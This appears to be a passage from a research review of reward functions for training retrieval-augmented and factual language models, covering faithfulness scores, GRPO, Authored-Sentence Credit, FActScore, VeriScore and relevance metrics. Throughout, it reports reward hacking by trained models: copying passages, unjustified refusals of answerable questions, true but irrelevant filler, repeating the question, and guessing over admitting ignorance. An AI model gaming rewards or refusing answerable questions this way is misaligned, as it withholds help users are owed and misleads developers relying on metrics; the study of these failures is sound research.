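Refusing earned a high reward because the checker usually accepted it. Even if every other answer had earned full marks, the refusals must have averaged at least 0.87 for the reward to reach 92.0. Each refusal is a sentence that can be scored, unlike the refusals in the previous section, which contain no statements to score. It typically states that the passages do not contain the answer, and it copies nothing. Many of these refusals were unjustified. Across all the models and test sets, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were for questions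 that the passages answered at least in part.

For DPO, the preferred answer in each pair was the one with the higher share of supported sentences, and copying rose to 53.4%. Pham and colleagues then trained only on pairs in which both answers copied almost equally and had nearly the same number of sentences. Copying rose less, from 38.8% to 44.9%. It may have still risen because better-supported sentences tend to stay close to the passages even when they are not copies. Among sentences the model wrote itself, the checker accepted 75% of the third that least resembled the passages and 91% of the third that most resembled them.

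*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that models learn to write less. The reward was 1 if an answer contained no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. A judge checked answers against the passages supplied with the question, or against world knowledge if there were none. In Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, while coverage of the key points that a good answer should contain fell from 0.459 to 0.334. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the average number of claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

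An all-or-nothing reward strongly favors short answers. Suppose each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A 20-sentence answer is then fully supported 36% of the time, and an 8-sentence answer 66% of the time. On average, 95% of the sentences in either answer would be supported, so under a reward based on that share, cutting sentences helps only if the model cuts those less likely to be supported. Wang and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, because answer length collapsed within a few training steps in early runs.

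### Why one advantage for the whole answer makes things worse

GRPO compares whole answers and applies the same advantage to every word in an answer, so whether a sentence is reinforced or discouraged depends partly on the sentences around it. Pham and colleagues illustrate this with two answers of three sentences each. In the first, all three sentences are supported, but one is copied. In the second, two sentences are what they call grounded, meaning authored, informative and supported, and the third is unsupported.

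The first answer, a single copied sentence, gets a reward of 1. The second gets 2/3 because one of its three sentences is unsupported. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two grounded sentences less likely. If the second answer had left out its unsupported sentence, its reward would also have been 1, and training would not have made its grounded sentences less likely. Training therefore favors writing less, even when a shorter answer has no other benefit.

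Pham and colleagues calculated which sentences GRPO would make more or less likely in answers from the four models they studied. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of the grounded sentences, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones, but only 20.7% of the unsupported authored ones. GRPO is therefore reasonably good at discouraging unsupported statements, but it barely distinguishes grounded writing from copying.

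### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a fix, Authored-Sentence Credit, that changes both the score and the comparison. Each sentence gets credit only if it passes three tests.

The copy test gives a sentence zero credit if at least half of it consists of stretches of five or more words that also occur in the passages. The vacuity test then gives the checker the question in place of the passages. If the checker still accepts the sentence, the sentence needed no evidence and also gets zero credit.

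For the remaining sentences, the support test uses the checker's probability p that the passages support the sentence. The credit is zero if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise

credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5)

A sentence to which the checker assigns p = 0.6 earns a reward of 0.26, one with p = 0.9 earns 0.85, and one with p = 1 earns 1. A yes-or-no reward would give all three the same credit.

The method then pools the sentences from all eight answers to a question. It standardises each sentence's credit against this pool, as GRPO does with whole answers, and applies the resulting advantage only to the words of that sentence. In the example with two answers, suppose the checker assigns full confidence to every grounded sentence. Four of the six sentences earn a credit of 1 and two earn 0, so the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47.

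| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: two grounded sentences | +1 | +0.71 each |
| First answer: copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| Second answer: two grounded sentences | −1 | +0.71 each |
| Second answer: unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in its pool. That advantage is negative if at least one sentence in the pool earns credit and zero if none does, so training never reinforces the failing sentence. This guarantee covers only what the tests detect, and a close paraphrase can pass the copy test. It also does not limit how many sentences an answer contains.

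### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen models and two Llama models in this way and tested them on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, a language model from another family, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. A second checker counted the supported authored sentences in each answer. Both were held-out evaluators, meaning that neither had supplied any reward. The table gives averages over the five sets before and after training.

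| Model | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28 → 22 | 28 → 13 | 4.9 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30 → 24 | 26 → 13 | 5.3 → 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38 → 25 | 24 → 14 | 4.7 → 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 → 16.1 | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40 → 25 | 20 → 14 | 4.3 → 2.5 |

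In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate of authored sentences fell, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose, by a median of 46%. Exact match on ASQA stayed within one point of its original value. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, improved most in absolute terms but remained unreliable. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, a quarter of its authored sentences were still unsupported.

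The error rate alone would have been misleading. On Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty cut the error rate to 3.1%, compared with 5.4% for Authored-Sentence Credit, but the GRPO model declined 44% of all questions and its answers were little more than half as long as before. The original reward also favored GRPO with a KL penalty, averaging 92.7 over all 20 combinations, compared with 90.6 for Authored-Sentence Credit, so a developer choosing by reward would have picked the model that refused more.

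Whole-answer comparisons were less favourable to the method. Gemma and a second judge, from Mistral, compared its answers with those of the original models. Its win rates were 51.0% and 49.1%, with ties counted as half a win, so the comparisons showed no overall improvement. Against GRPO with a KL penalty, its win rates were about 56%, but Gemma's figure dropped to 50.1% after a correction for answer length. Pham and colleagues point out that the correction also removes credit for additional supported sentences, since these make an answer longer.

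Two graduate-level annotators also checked the results without knowing which model had written each sentence. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they labelled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). This is a relative reduction of about 25%, compared with 38% when Gemma judged the same model on the same question set. The samples differ, but the human result supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

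The annotators also compared whole answers, preferring the new method to the original model in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that they preferred the new method to GRPO with a KL penalty is stronger, at 28 pairs to 14.

### Which parts of the method matter

Pham and colleagues removed one component at a time from the training of Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose from 22% to 33%, higher than before training. Without the vacuity test, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 13% to 19%, and the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%, higher than the original model's 6.2%.

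They also restored GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer while keeping the three tests. The model then wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own, but the error rate rose on four of the five question sets. Comparing sentences without the copy and vacuity tests was not enough either. A version that rewarded each supported sentence separately, but lacked those tests, copied more than the original model in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

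The benefit of the graded credit is less certain. Replacing it with a yes-or-no credit raised the error rate on all five sets, but often only slightly. On ASQA, the rate rose from 4.0% to 4.6%. Two training runs of the full method that differed only in random seed gave 4.5% and 3.4% on the same questions, which is a larger difference.

A model could learn to evade the copy test by copying just under half of each sentence. Pham and colleagues looked for this, but the share of authored sentences just below the threshold fell from 11.3% before training to 9.2% after. Close paraphrases also became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. Each run made only one pass through the training questions, so heavier optimisation could still lead to evasion.

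### Refusals, relevance and other limits

The method discourages refusals even when refusing is right. A refusal usually earns nothing because it fails the vacuity or the support test, while a sentence on a related subject can earn full credit. Before training, the models refused mostly for good reason. By Gemma's assessment, the passages lacked the answer in 85% of 575 refusals. After training with Authored-Sentence Credit, the models answered most of these questions, but the new answers had a win rate of only 32% when Gemma compared them with the original refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate objective for justified refusals.

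None of the three tests checks whether a sentence is relevant. In one published example, the question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The passage states that California does not tax winnings from its own lottery, and Qwen3.5-4B gave that answer after training with the new method. It then explained federal withholding and described how jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and annual instalments. All of this came from the passage, but the payment options had nothing to do with tax. Sentences like these raise the count of supported authored sentences without helping the person who asked.

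The evidence is also limited because Pham and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, used two training collections, and ran each competing method only once per model. The reward is calculated as if the passages were correct, so in the bridge example from the first section, a model could state the misprinted length in its own words and receive full credit.

### Is copying a fault at all?

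A reader can check a quotation more easily than a paraphrase, but copied text may not answer the question. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had people grade the answers of four commercial systems. The systems that stayed closest to their sources had the most accurate citations, with a correlation of 0.80. They also tended to get the lowest usefulness ratings, and the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant statements about biological evolution. These correlations are based on only four systems, whose average usefulness ratings ranged from 4.34 to 4.62, so the pattern may not hold for other systems.

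Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* and train models to copy more. They noticed that models that copied more in RAGTruth also made fewer unsupported statements. They then prompted a model to build answers from sentences in the passages, filtered the results for faithfulness, relevance and fluency, and used the best as preferred answers in DPO. The training data came from only 365 questions.

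FaithEval tests whether a model follows passages that contradict established facts. The trained version of Llama-3-8B scored 92.8% on it, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples. Accuracy also rose when the passages were true, from an average of 84.5% to 94.4% across three models on two sets of harder questions.

These findings conflict with those of Pham and colleagues less than they seem to. Long and colleagues trained for correctness as well as support. Where a correct answer was known, they attached it to the preferred response and wrong answers to other copied responses. Without this step, accuracy often fell almost to that of the untrained model. Their training therefore taught the model to reach the right conclusion from copied evidence. Their tests mostly scored that conclusion and did not measure the amount of information in long answers,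 which collapsed under plain GRPO.

Long and colleagues also distinguish useful copying from blind copying. Another method in their comparison copied 99% of its words but mentioned the expected answer in only 18% of its FaithEval responses, while their own model copied 84% and mentioned it in 37%. Copying helped little when the evidence was ambiguous. On medical questions that experts had easily agreed on, accuracy for Llama-3-8B rose from 75% to 87%. On questions where the experts had at first disagreed, it rose only from 49% to 51%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly. Long and colleagues warn that their approach, though successful on FaithEval, may reproduce incorrect sources word for word.

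Pham and colleagues' results suggest that plain faithfulness rewards work poorly even for applications that prefer quotation, though the researchers think the rewards already serve those applications well. A legal or medical tool that quotes its sources still has to quote everything relevant, and plain GRPO produced 14-word answers that omitted much of what people had asked for.

Which text a model copies may matter more than how much it copies. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Copy Less, Ground More*, looking at the reasoning that models write before answering questions about long documents. They used generated arithmetic problems, for which they knew exactly which parts of the text were needed. In DeepSeek-V3.2's correct solutions, a larger share of the copied text came from those parts than in its incorrect ones. Accuracy was between 55% and 64% when less than 40% of the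 reasoning was copied, but above that level it fell to 11% and eventually to zero.

These are correlations, but Fang and colleagues also turned the idea into a reward. It gives credit for a correct answer, adds a bonus for overlap with the necessary text and subtracts a penalty for overlap with the rest. Across five benchmarks, it improved average scores by up to 4.6 points over training on correctness alone. Without the penalty, a model could earn the bonus by copying the entire document. The reward can be computed only if the trainer knows which parts are necessary. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues created these labels by selecting a few passages and then having a language model write a question that those passages could answer, but questions from real users come without them.

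## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for the share of correct facts?

When a model answers from memory, there are no retrieved passages to check its answer against, so a checker has to look up each fact in an encyclopedia or on the web. As with faithfulness, the score is the share of facts that the evidence supports. Several groups have used this score as a reward, mostly for models without retrieval, but the incentives carry over to RAG. The trained models often gave as many correct facts as before, or more, but the facts were less relevant to the question.

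### How FActScore and VeriScore count facts

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies and graded them against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse to grade, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore therefore uses the same two steps as the Ragas faithfulness score. A language model splits each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, and the checker judges each fact against Wikipedia passages retrieved for it.

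The score is an average over the questions that the model answered, so it excludes refusals. Based on human labels, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%.

With the best checker for each system, the automated score came within 2 points of the human score, partly because the checker's errors cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller checker did, but its overall score was often less accurate because most of its errors were in the same direction: it accepted unsupported facts. A reward is used to compare single answers, and errors are less likely to cancel within one answer than across many.

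*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the approach to other kinds of questions. Its metric extracts only claims that evidence could settle, skipping opinions, advice and fiction. It turns each claim into a Google query and checks the claim against up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Otherwise it counts as unsupported, even if the results leave it undecided. Annotators who checked 320 claims found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest undecided. The score therefore favours claims that a search engine can easily confirm, whether or not they are the most useful.

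### Precision with little recall

Both metrics measure precision, the share of an answer's facts that are correct. Measuring recall requires a list of the facts that belong in an answer, such as nuggets. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or refusing more often. Their example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession. Stopping early also raises the score, since facts near the end of an answer were less accurate in all three systems they studied.

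VeriScore includes a term called recall, but it is only a count. With P for precision, S for the number of supported claims and K for the median number of claims that models write for that type of question, the score is

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose K, the number of correct claims needed for full recall, is 20. An answer with one correct claim and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, so it scores about 0.10. An answer with 20 correct claims out of 25 scores 0.89. The formula penalises brevity, but it doesn't check whether the claims are relevant to the question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) therefore overstates what recall measures when it treats it as a measure of helpfulness.

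K also depends on which models are being compared. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same biographies with different values of K. An untrained Llama model's score fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29.

In the human version of FActScore, annotators could label a fact irrelevant, and did so for roughly 8 to 15% of facts, depending on the system. These facts lowered the score, because it was the share of supported facts among all supported, unsupported and irrelevant ones. ChatGPT scored 58.3% by this measure. The automated checker can only label a fact supported or unsupported, so it can count a true but irrelevant fact as supported.

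### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first posted in August 2025 and revised in July 2026, turned VeriScore into a training reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length before answering factual questions from memory. The original VeriScore code took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. With F for the number of supported claims and T for the total, the reward is

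R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's, otherwise 0]

Llama-3.1-8B, as it was before this training, is both the base model and the judge. The first term of the reward is for precision, the second for detail, and the third for relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The change also affects longer answers:

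one correct fact: 1/2 = 0.50

fifty correct facts: 50/51 = 0.98

Plain precision would be 1 in both cases. An answer with 24 errors among 50 claims scores 26/51, or 0.51, slightly more than an answer with a single correct fact. The first term rewards additional facts even when λ is zero, as Amatya and colleagues also point out.

A short calculation gives the price of each extra claim. Suppose an answer gains one more claim, which the search will support with probability p. The expected value of the first term becomes (F + p)/(T + 2), which is higher than before whenever

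p > F/(T + 1)

An extra claim therefore raises the term's expected value if its chance of passing exceeds the term's current value. That value is always below 1, so a claim certain to pass always raises it. General knowledge supplies many such claims. An answer with 6 supported claims out of 10 scores 6/11, or 0.55, and adding 20 safe generalities raises this to 26/31, or 0.84.

Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer was precise and detailed, but only one of its facts was about Wildes.

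### What each term did

Chen and colleagues trained models on different combinations of the three terms to separate their effects. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the base model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported facts per answer | Unsupported facts per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
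| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on the precision term alone raised precision by 24.7 points and more than halved the number of unsupported facts, but GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term produced the highest precision of any run and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

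The number of supported facts rose in every run, so the problem was that answers drifted from the question, not that they became too short. Chen and colleagues warn that optimising for factuality alone leads to much shorter answers, and something similar happened before reinforcement learning, when they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported facts fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They selected those answers by plain precision, without the extra 1 in the denominator, which may partly explain why supported facts fell at this stage but rose in the later runs.

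Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision only 1.6 points lower than when training on precision alone. Chen and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The bonus of 0.1 is therefore worth about as much as ten points of precision, so it can decide between sampled answers that are similarly accurate.

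Padding can still raise the total reward if it adds more through the detail term than it loses through the relevance term. With λ at 0.1, multiplying 1 + F by e (about 2.7) adds as much to the reward as winning the comparison does. With λ at 0.01, 1 + F would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000 to add the same amount. This fits the last two rows of the table, where giving the detail term more weight added 11 supported facts per answer and lowered the win rate back below 50%.

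Some of the improvement is visible in the text. The base model's description of Bellevue Hospital in New York included an invented founder and an invented number of emergency visits. The trained model's description omitted both and added the correct street address. It also gave the address and the founding year twice, and VeriScore can credit a repeated claim each time it appears.

No human graded the answers, so it is uncertain how much better they are for readers. Chen and colleagues cite the cost of human grading, which Min and colleagues put at about $4 per answer. The evaluation was also similar to the training reward. VeriScore again measured precision, though different models extracted and checked the claims. The reward's relevance term favored answers judged better than the base model's, and the win rate measured the same thing with a stronger judge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge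 that the model may have adapted to quirks of VeriScore.

### Offline training has the same gap

Before using GRPO, Chen and colleagues tried DPO. For each question, they sampled ten answers and paired the two with the largest difference in precision, provided their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The length condition kept the model from learning to favor shorter answers. Precision rose to 67.8% and supported facts to 25.7 per answer, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

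Chen and colleagues credit GRPO's better result to both online training and the fuller reward. The main comparison, a win rate of 37.8% for DPO against 54.4% for GRPO, combines the two, since the DPO pairs contained no signal about relevance. GRPO on the precision term alone is a closer match to DPO, and its win rate was 43.5%. On that comparison, about 6 of the 17 points came with the switch to online training and 11 with the relevance term. Amatya and colleagues likewise found that the choice between online and offline training mattered little across five published methods for improving factuality.

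### Padding under an independent test

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce all five methods, including the three-term reward with λ at zero, as in its released code. For that reward, they could run only about a tenth of the published training steps, and they updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual questions, while the number of supported facts fell. The original paper reported precision gains of about 20 points on each. Amatya and colleagues caution that their result applies to the shortened training run and not to the method at full scale.

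The model could earn a high reward without writing about the person requested. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it wrote that it had no information about him, described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. The untrained model's biographies contained about 12 supported claims out of 28, which would earn 0.41, or 0.51 with the full relevance bonus.

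These examples come from a first run without the relevance term. In a second run that included it, the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler. Filler appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, the low end of the 36 to 46% range among models that wrote long answers, so the short training did not create the tendency to add it. The reward favors filler, but this experiment cannot show how much more of it a full run would produce.

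VeriScore's results also depend on filler. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting irrelevant claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general questions for every model that wrote at length. Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they also agreed with the relevance filter on 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed, so the real drop in precision is probably smaller.

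### True claims that carry no information

A model can inflate its precision while staying on topic. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would give a biography of Joe Biden a perfect score. They trained one version of Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious facts and another to repeat easy facts in different words. The ordinary model had a FActScore of 54.0%, while the trained versions scored 83.0% and 78.0%, respectively. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious facts.

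Obvious facts can also offset errors in the score. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of their supported claims and appended sentences from the specially trained models. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, filters claims before the checker sees them. It starts from a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim c a weight according to how surprising it is given that list:

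weight = −log P(c | obvious statements)

A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core discards claims that follow from the obvious statements, then selects from the rest the set with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. With this filter, the ordinary Mistral model scored 49.6%, the one trained on obvious facts 36.2% and the repetitive one 21.9%. GPT-2's obvious biographies fell to 0.7%.

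This alone would not have let Core stop the answer about Leon Wildes, because facts about immigration law are neither obvious nor repetitive. Jiang and colleagues also describe a relevance check that gives off-topic claims zero weight. They tested Core as a metric but did not train a model against it, so it is unknown how well it would work under optimisation.

Models can learn to write true but empty statements without being taught to. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that designed the three-term reward, trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general answer quality, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. They found two shortcuts in the outputs: irrelevant facts and broad statements that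 were trivially true.

### Other ways to cover what precision omits

Chen, Asai and colleagues recommend a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer that is already free of contradictions therefore cannot raise its reward. With this reward, the share of incorrect claims fell to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims dropped only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed errors.

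That is a better result than with the all-or-nothing reward for supported sentences, under which coverage of key points fell. The better result depended on the KL penalty, because with a weaker one the model wrote short, uninformative answers. The researchers also planned to stop training if any of their usefulness benchmarks dropped by more than 10%, so the reward may not be the only reason the scores were preserved.

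A developer can also set a minimum number of facts. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, did this for a RAG system that answers questions about financial data. They split each answer into units made up of an entity, a metric, a value and a date, and a language model checked each unit against the retrieved documents. The reward is

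r = ½ × e^(−η × min(errors, γ)) + ½ × [1 if the answer has at least as many units as the base model's, otherwise 0]

Here η controls how quickly the reward falls with each error, and γ caps the number of errors that count. The first half of the reward depends on the number of errors, not their share, so correct facts add nothing to it, and leaving out a risky fact can raise it but never lower it. The second half counteracts this incentive to leave facts out. An answer that meets the minimum always earns more than 0.5, and one that falls short earns at most 0.5, however accurate it is.

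Yin and colleagues trained two models with and without the minimum. The table shows the average number of units per answer on a public test set about stocks and on their own test set, which also covers funds and economic indicators.

| Model and test set | Before training | Errors only | Errors and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, public set | 11.4 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, public set | 13.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
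| Llama-3.1-8B, own set | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, own set | 10.8 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

Without the minimum, answers lost facts on the public set but gained some on the other set, so a reward based on errors does not always shorten answers. In all four cases, GPT-4o graded faithfulness 0.4 to 1.4 points higher with the minimum than without it, so the minimum did not reduce accuracy.

The minimum counts all units, even incorrect or irrelevant ones, a weakness that these experiments did not test. If the base model reached its total by inventing figures, the trained model must match that total or lose half the reward. Yin and colleagues did not measure relevance or overall usefulness, so their results cannot show whether the additional facts helped anyone.

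Checking an answer against a list of facts it should contain deals with relevance more directly, since a list for Leon Wildes would not include a fact about immigration law. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the truthfulness of an answer's claims with the share of facts on a checklist that the answer includes. The checklist draws on verified knowledge that the base model expressed, so it can omit important facts the model never knew.

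Recall, like precision, is a poor reward on its own. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions and rewarded it for covering a list of required points. Its answers became longer and less accurate, and GPT-5.4 chose them over the base model's only 10.6% of the time. They then added a precision term, the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary for covering the list. They combined precision and recall with a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. With equal weights, a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.9 give 0.33, whereas their ordinary average is 0.55. Coverage stayed about the same, and the win rate rose to 68.0%.

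## Can a relevance score be raised without making answers more useful?

The padded answers in the previous section were accurate but strayed from the question, so developers may also want to reward relevance. They could use the Ragas answer relevance score, which compares the user's question with questions a language model generates from the answer. They could also have a language model judge relevance directly, as in the relevance term of the three-term factuality reward. Either score can rise without the answers improving, although optimising against a judge has also brought real improvements.

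### Relevant but wrong

The Ragas documentation page *answer relevance* uses the question "When was the first super bowl?" as an example. The answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917. If the answer gave the year as 1976, a language model would most likely still generate a question such as "When was the first Super Bowl held?" from it. The wrong year should therefore barely change the score, like the wrong length in the bridge example.

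In GRPO, two answers that differ only in the year would get nearly equal rewards, and training would reinforce one or the other depending on chance differences in the wording of the generated questions.

*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) reports a similar case from tests of how RAG systems respond to changes in their documents. One question asked what obstacle a runner named Emily had faced in her marathon training, and the system correctly answered "a minor ankle sprain". When the researchers changed where the system splits documents into passages, without changing the content, it answered that she had struggled to balance running with a full-time job. A language model could guess the same question from either answer, so answer relevance gives little reason to prefer the correct one.

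*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) compared scores for answers based on right and wrong passages, using 715 questions experts had written about mobile network standards. The system retrieved one passage per question, and in one configuration it found the right passage for 502 questions and a wrong one for the other 213. Factual correctness, which compares an answer's statements with a reference answer, averaged 0.77 with the right passage and 0.24 with a wrong one. Answer relevance differed much less, averaging 0.78 with the right passage and 0.74 with a wrong one.

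The choice of embedding model mattered far more. For answers based on the right passage, average relevance ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 across four embedding models, while factual correctness stayed at 0.76 or 0.77. Roychowdhury and colleagues point out that many embedding models give even unrelated sentences high similarity scores. Such an offset, if constant, would cancel out in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but a rule like "accept answers above 0.8" would not carry over from one embedding model to another.

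### Repeating the question

The Super Bowl answer scored 0.917 rather than 1 because the generated questions differed slightly from the user's. The easiest way to raise the score is to repeat the question in the answer. If an answer began "When was the first super bowl? It was in", the language model generating the questions could copy that wording exactly, and the score should approach 1 even if the year that followed was wrong.

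Answers that don't restate the question can score very badly, because a language model can infer almost nothing about what the user asked from a bare "12.5". Kim and colleagues tested whether Ragas scores below 0.3 identify wrong answers. In four sets of financial questions where each answer was a single number, answer relevance flagged at least 98.7% of the wrong answers, but only 6 to 7% of the answers it flagged were wrong. About 6 to 7% of all the answers were wrong, so it must have flagged nearly every answer.

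A model trained on this score would have a strong incentive to write "The company's operating margin in 2019 was 12.5%" instead of just "12.5%". The full sentence may be easier to read, but the user already knows what they asked, and the number is no more likely to be right. The financial results show that this incentive exists, but not how far a trained model would follow it. On a fifth set, where the answers were in ordinary language, 22% of the warnings were correct, roughly twice the overall error rate, so the score was somewhat informative there.

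Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCORE* that shared keywords can also raise the score. They study answers for professionals who protect infrastructure from natural hazards. If an answer mentions the same hazard and type of infrastructure as the original question, the question generated from it will be similar to the original, even if the answer's advice is poor. To prevent this, they replace such terms with placeholders before a language model generates questions from the answer. For example, "electrical grid" becomes "[INFRASTRUCTURE]".

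Masking should make repeating keywords less effective at raising the score, but it also hides details that separate a useful answer from a generic one. Shomee and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o's answers contained more specific details that the sources supported. Gemini's changed less when the researchers altered the hazard or location in the question, which they take as a sign that its answers were more generic. Yet GPT-4o did not score clearly higher on masked relevance. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and Gemini 0.68. With Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, GPT-4o scored 0.73 and Gemini 0.83.

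People find relevance hard to grade too. Two annotators rated each of 50 answers in this study, and the rank correlation between their relevance ratings was only 0.22. The automatic scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.32 to 0.33. Shomee and colleagues conclude that the metric is a reasonable stand-in for a human, since it agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other. But because the annotators agreed so weakly, this is weak evidence that the metric would make a good reward. The two annotators in the original Ragas study agreed on relevance about 90% of the time, but they were comparing ordinary answers with deliberately incomplete ones.

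### Admitting ignorance scores zero

NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, the documentation of a reimplementation of the Ragas score, says the generated-question method gives an answer a score of zero if the language model marks every generated question as coming from a noncommittal answer. This rule stops a model from getting a high relevance score by dodging the question, but it also penalises a model that correctly reports that the passages don't contain the answer.

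Suppose the retrieved passages don't give the date of the first Super Bowl. Of four sampled answers, two admit this and score 0, while two guess different years and score 0.9. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.45, so each guess gets an advantage of +1 and each admission gets −1. Training makes guessing more likely, although at least one of the guesses must be wrong.

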